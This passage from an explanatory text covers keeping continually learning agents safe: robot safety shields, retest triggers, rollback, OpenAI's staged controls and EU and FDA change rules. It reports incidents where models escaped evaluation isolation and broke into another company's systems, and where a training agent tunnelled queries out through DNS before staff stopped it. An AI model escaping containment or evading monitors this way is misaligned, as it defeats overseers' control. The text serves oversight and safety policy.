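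This method assumes a safe starting point and a correct limit on how abruptly safety can change. Liquid sloshes much more at certain rhythms, so the gap may shrink suddenly at one speed. A designer who measured the gap only at other speeds would set the limit too low.

### An action the model doesn't include

When the owner fits a suction cup, the shield's model has no entry for what suction does, so the shield can't check whether the next state is in W. If the shield blocks unknown actions, the robot never learns to use the cup. The guarantee for the old actions still holds if the cup doesn't affect them, but a heavy cup may change how the arm swings, which would make the old entries wrong too. If the shield allows unknown actions, there is no guarantee.

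Confidence bounds have a similar difficulty. A robot can measure how far a new speed is from the speeds it has tried, but it has no comparable measure of how far lifting a glass by suction is from grasping it. LAICA's assumption that similar actions have similar effects helps little with an action this different.

Losing an action can also break the guarantee. A shield may allow the robot to turn on a hob because the robot can turn it off later. If the wrist motor then fails while the hob is on, the robot has no safe action left, so its state is no longer in W. A new sensor, by contrast, can let the shield block fewer actions. If the robot can detect a wet table, the designer can split each cell into a wet and a dry state and block the push from cell 3 only when the table is wet.

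A cautious procedure is to block the new action in the owner's kitchen, collect data on it in the test kitchen, extend the model, recalculate W and only then unblock the action. This restores the shield, but with a weaker guarantee. After 300 trials of the suction cup without a dropped glass, the tester can be 95% confident that it drops fewer than about 1% of glasses under the same conditions, but she can't conclude that it never drops one.

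### When to repeat the whole test

Repeating the full safety test after each of 40 daily skills would be unaffordable, so the manufacturer has to choose in advance which changes call for it. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a European think tank on regulation, gives a useful list of places where a change can alter a system's risks:

- the model, for example through retraining or a new kind of input;
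- the system around it, such as added tools, data sources or instructions;
- the safeguards, such as filters and safety thresholds;
- the organisation, such as who supervises the system.

People easily overlook the last of these. Even if the robot's software hasn't changed, an owner who used to stay in the kitchen while it worked may now go out, leaving nobody there to stop it.

New hardware, new permissions, a different base model and weaker supervision are all good reasons for a full retest, but retesting only after these changes would miss a slow drift through hundreds of small skills. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, has looked at how to tell when a modified general-purpose model has become a new one. One approach compares the model's abilities or its answers to particular questions before and after the change, and the other uses indirect measures of the modification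 itself. The first would suit the robot, whose manufacturer could run it through the same 200 situations every month and order a full retest if it behaved differently in more than ten.

Time can also trigger an evaluation. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, lists specific evaluation timelines among the elements that developers' policies share, such as tests during training, before release and after release. An ability can trigger stricter controls. When OpenAI decided on August 7, 2026 that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, it extended mandatory monitoring from training and evaluation to every use of the model with tools.

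### Undoing a change and finding its cause

Deleting a bad skill is often not enough, because other skills may call it and the agent may have used its results in notes or to train its network. It is safer to save the whole agent before each batch of learning and restore the last good version, though this also discards any good skills learned since. Neither method undoes actions the agent has already taken, such as breaking a glass or sending an email.

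To find the cause of a fault, the manufacturer needs a log of every change, with its origin and the tests it passed, and a record of which version of each skill ran when. Suppose the robot starts dropping plates after a batch of 40 new skills. A tester can restore the old version, add half of the new skills and check whether the fault returns. If only one skill is faulty, she now knows which half contains it, and she can find it in at most six tests by continuing to split the remaining skills in half.

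If the fault appears in only one run out of five, a single run with no dropped plates is weak evidence that the fault is absent. She needs 21 clean runs to have less than a 1% chance of missing it, so the search could take 126 runs. If the fault occurs only when two skills are present together, halving the set of skills may separate them, and the fault will then appear in neither half. Sheth and colleagues add that open-ended systems are hard to reproduce, because small differences grow and nobody can easily recreate the feedback the agent received from its surroundings. The log should therefore include what the agent observed as well as what it did.

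### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company controls its most capable models. OpenAI designed these measures for frontier models, not specifically for open-ended learners. The stages in the table come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

| Stage | Who uses the model, and where | Main safeguards |
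|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Staff, with access to the internet, internal messages and source code | Alignment, classifiers that detect dangerous requests or actions, monitoring |
| Release | The public and other organisations | Alignment, classifiers, investigation afterwards |

A model moves to the next stage only after a review of both the model and its safeguards. OpenAI relies on isolation at the research stage because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. One of its reasons for strict controls at this stage is that a model in training takes many actions that no one checks individually. The same is true of a robot that practises all night.

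OpenAI tightened its requirements after models in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolation and broke into another company's systems in July 2026. METR investigated the incident. Frontier training now runs without an internet connection, behind several barriers, and OpenAI uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways through them.

Even so, on September 20, an agent training on search tasks used a remaining gap to send questions to an outside chatbot through DNS, the service that translates internet names into addresses. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent layers of blocking.

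The stopping mechanism is much faster than that. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the central system fails. The system acts where the models run, so researchers don't have to build a stop function into each program. In the September case, however, most of the delay came before the decision. Under OpenAI's rules from August, staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, but only for the most serious alerts. The manufacturer of a household robot must also decide what the robot should do when stopped, since freezing with a pan over a lit hob isn't safe.

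Each version of a model passes through the three stages once. An agent that keeps learning would have to take every batch of skills through them, first in the test kitchen, then in the owner's kitchen with someone watching, and then in unsupervised use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* comes closer to what such an agent needs, because the company wants structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, as well as before release. Ideally these would be safety cases, complete arguments from evidence like those in aviation. OpenAI calls this an aspiration, since new complexity emerges with every level of ability.

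### Rules for systems that learn after release

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as programs that rank job applicants and AI safety components in some regulated products, to pass a conformity assessment before they reach the market. This assessment checks the system against the Act's requirements. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the first assessment didn't foresee and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that keeps learning is not substantial if the provider determined it in advance, at the first assessment, and included it in the technical documentation.

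In one of CERRE's examples, an employer takes a program for ranking outside applicants and also uses it to evaluate existing staff, with new data and video analysis. This is probably a substantial modification. It is less clear whether just retraining the program on last year's applications would count. Whoever makes a substantial modification becomes the provider, with the provider's duties, so an owner who adds tools to an agent may take on obligations that used to be the manufacturer's. Under general EU product guidance, the new assessment doesn't have to repeat tests of aspects that the change doesn't affect.

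These rules don't yet apply to high-risk systems. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason is that the technical standards are late. Only one had appeared by October 2026.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the modifications it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan together with the device, the manufacturer can make those modifications without applying again for each one. For example, a plan might allow a program that finds pneumonia on X-rays to learn from images taken by a new make of scanner, as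 long as it still detects a stated share of cases in a fixed test. The FDA expects the modifications to be specific and few enough to verify, and the device must keep its intended use.

Even a planned change to one program can cause problems in others that depend on it. CERRE describes a hospital where one program estimates the risk of an operation and others use its result to advise on anaesthesia and to set alarms on the ward. The provider improves the first program under a plan of this kind. The alarm program then receives risk scores that follow a different pattern from those it was tested on, and may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. Skills in an agent's library that call one another have the same problem.

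### Specifying changes when the tasks are unknown

A manufacturer that doesn't know which chores an owner will ask for can't list the skills the robot will learn, but it can limit how the robot carries them out. A plan might allow any skill that uses the existing motors, pushes with less than 20 newtons, stays half a metre from the stove and passes a fixed set of safety tests. This plan doesn't name specific chores, and the robot's problem can still be open-ended as Sigaud and colleagues define it.

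Limits of this kind might satisfy the EU rule because, as CERRE explains, learning after release has to stay within the bounds of the original risk assessment. A provider that sets wide bounds has more to test at the start but needs fewer new assessments later. But a statement that "the robot will learn new skills" determines nothing in advance, and a plan that limits only force and distance may still be too vague. The FDA's preference for a small number of specific modifications is harder to reconcile with open-ended learning, because it would let a developer plan for the robot to recalibrate a grasp but not to invent chores.

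A plan for learning does not cover a new intended purpose. A general assistant may take on a new purpose by itself, for instance by starting to rank job applicants after someone gives it access to personnel files. CERRE considers the current rule on changed purposes poorly suited to a system whose purpose emerges from its own behaviour, because the rule depends on a person having decided to change the purpose.

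Limits on means also fail when the harm depends on what an object or a message means to someone. A robot can drop a wedding ring into the bin while using far less than 20 newtons and staying well away from the stove. An agent with permission to send email can send a polite reply or a libel. The plan could require the agent to ask before it does anything irreversible, and the manufacturer can write that rule without knowing the tasks. But someone or something still has to recognise that a new skill has irreversible effects, and if nobody foresaw the skill, a reviewer can do this only after the agent has invented it.
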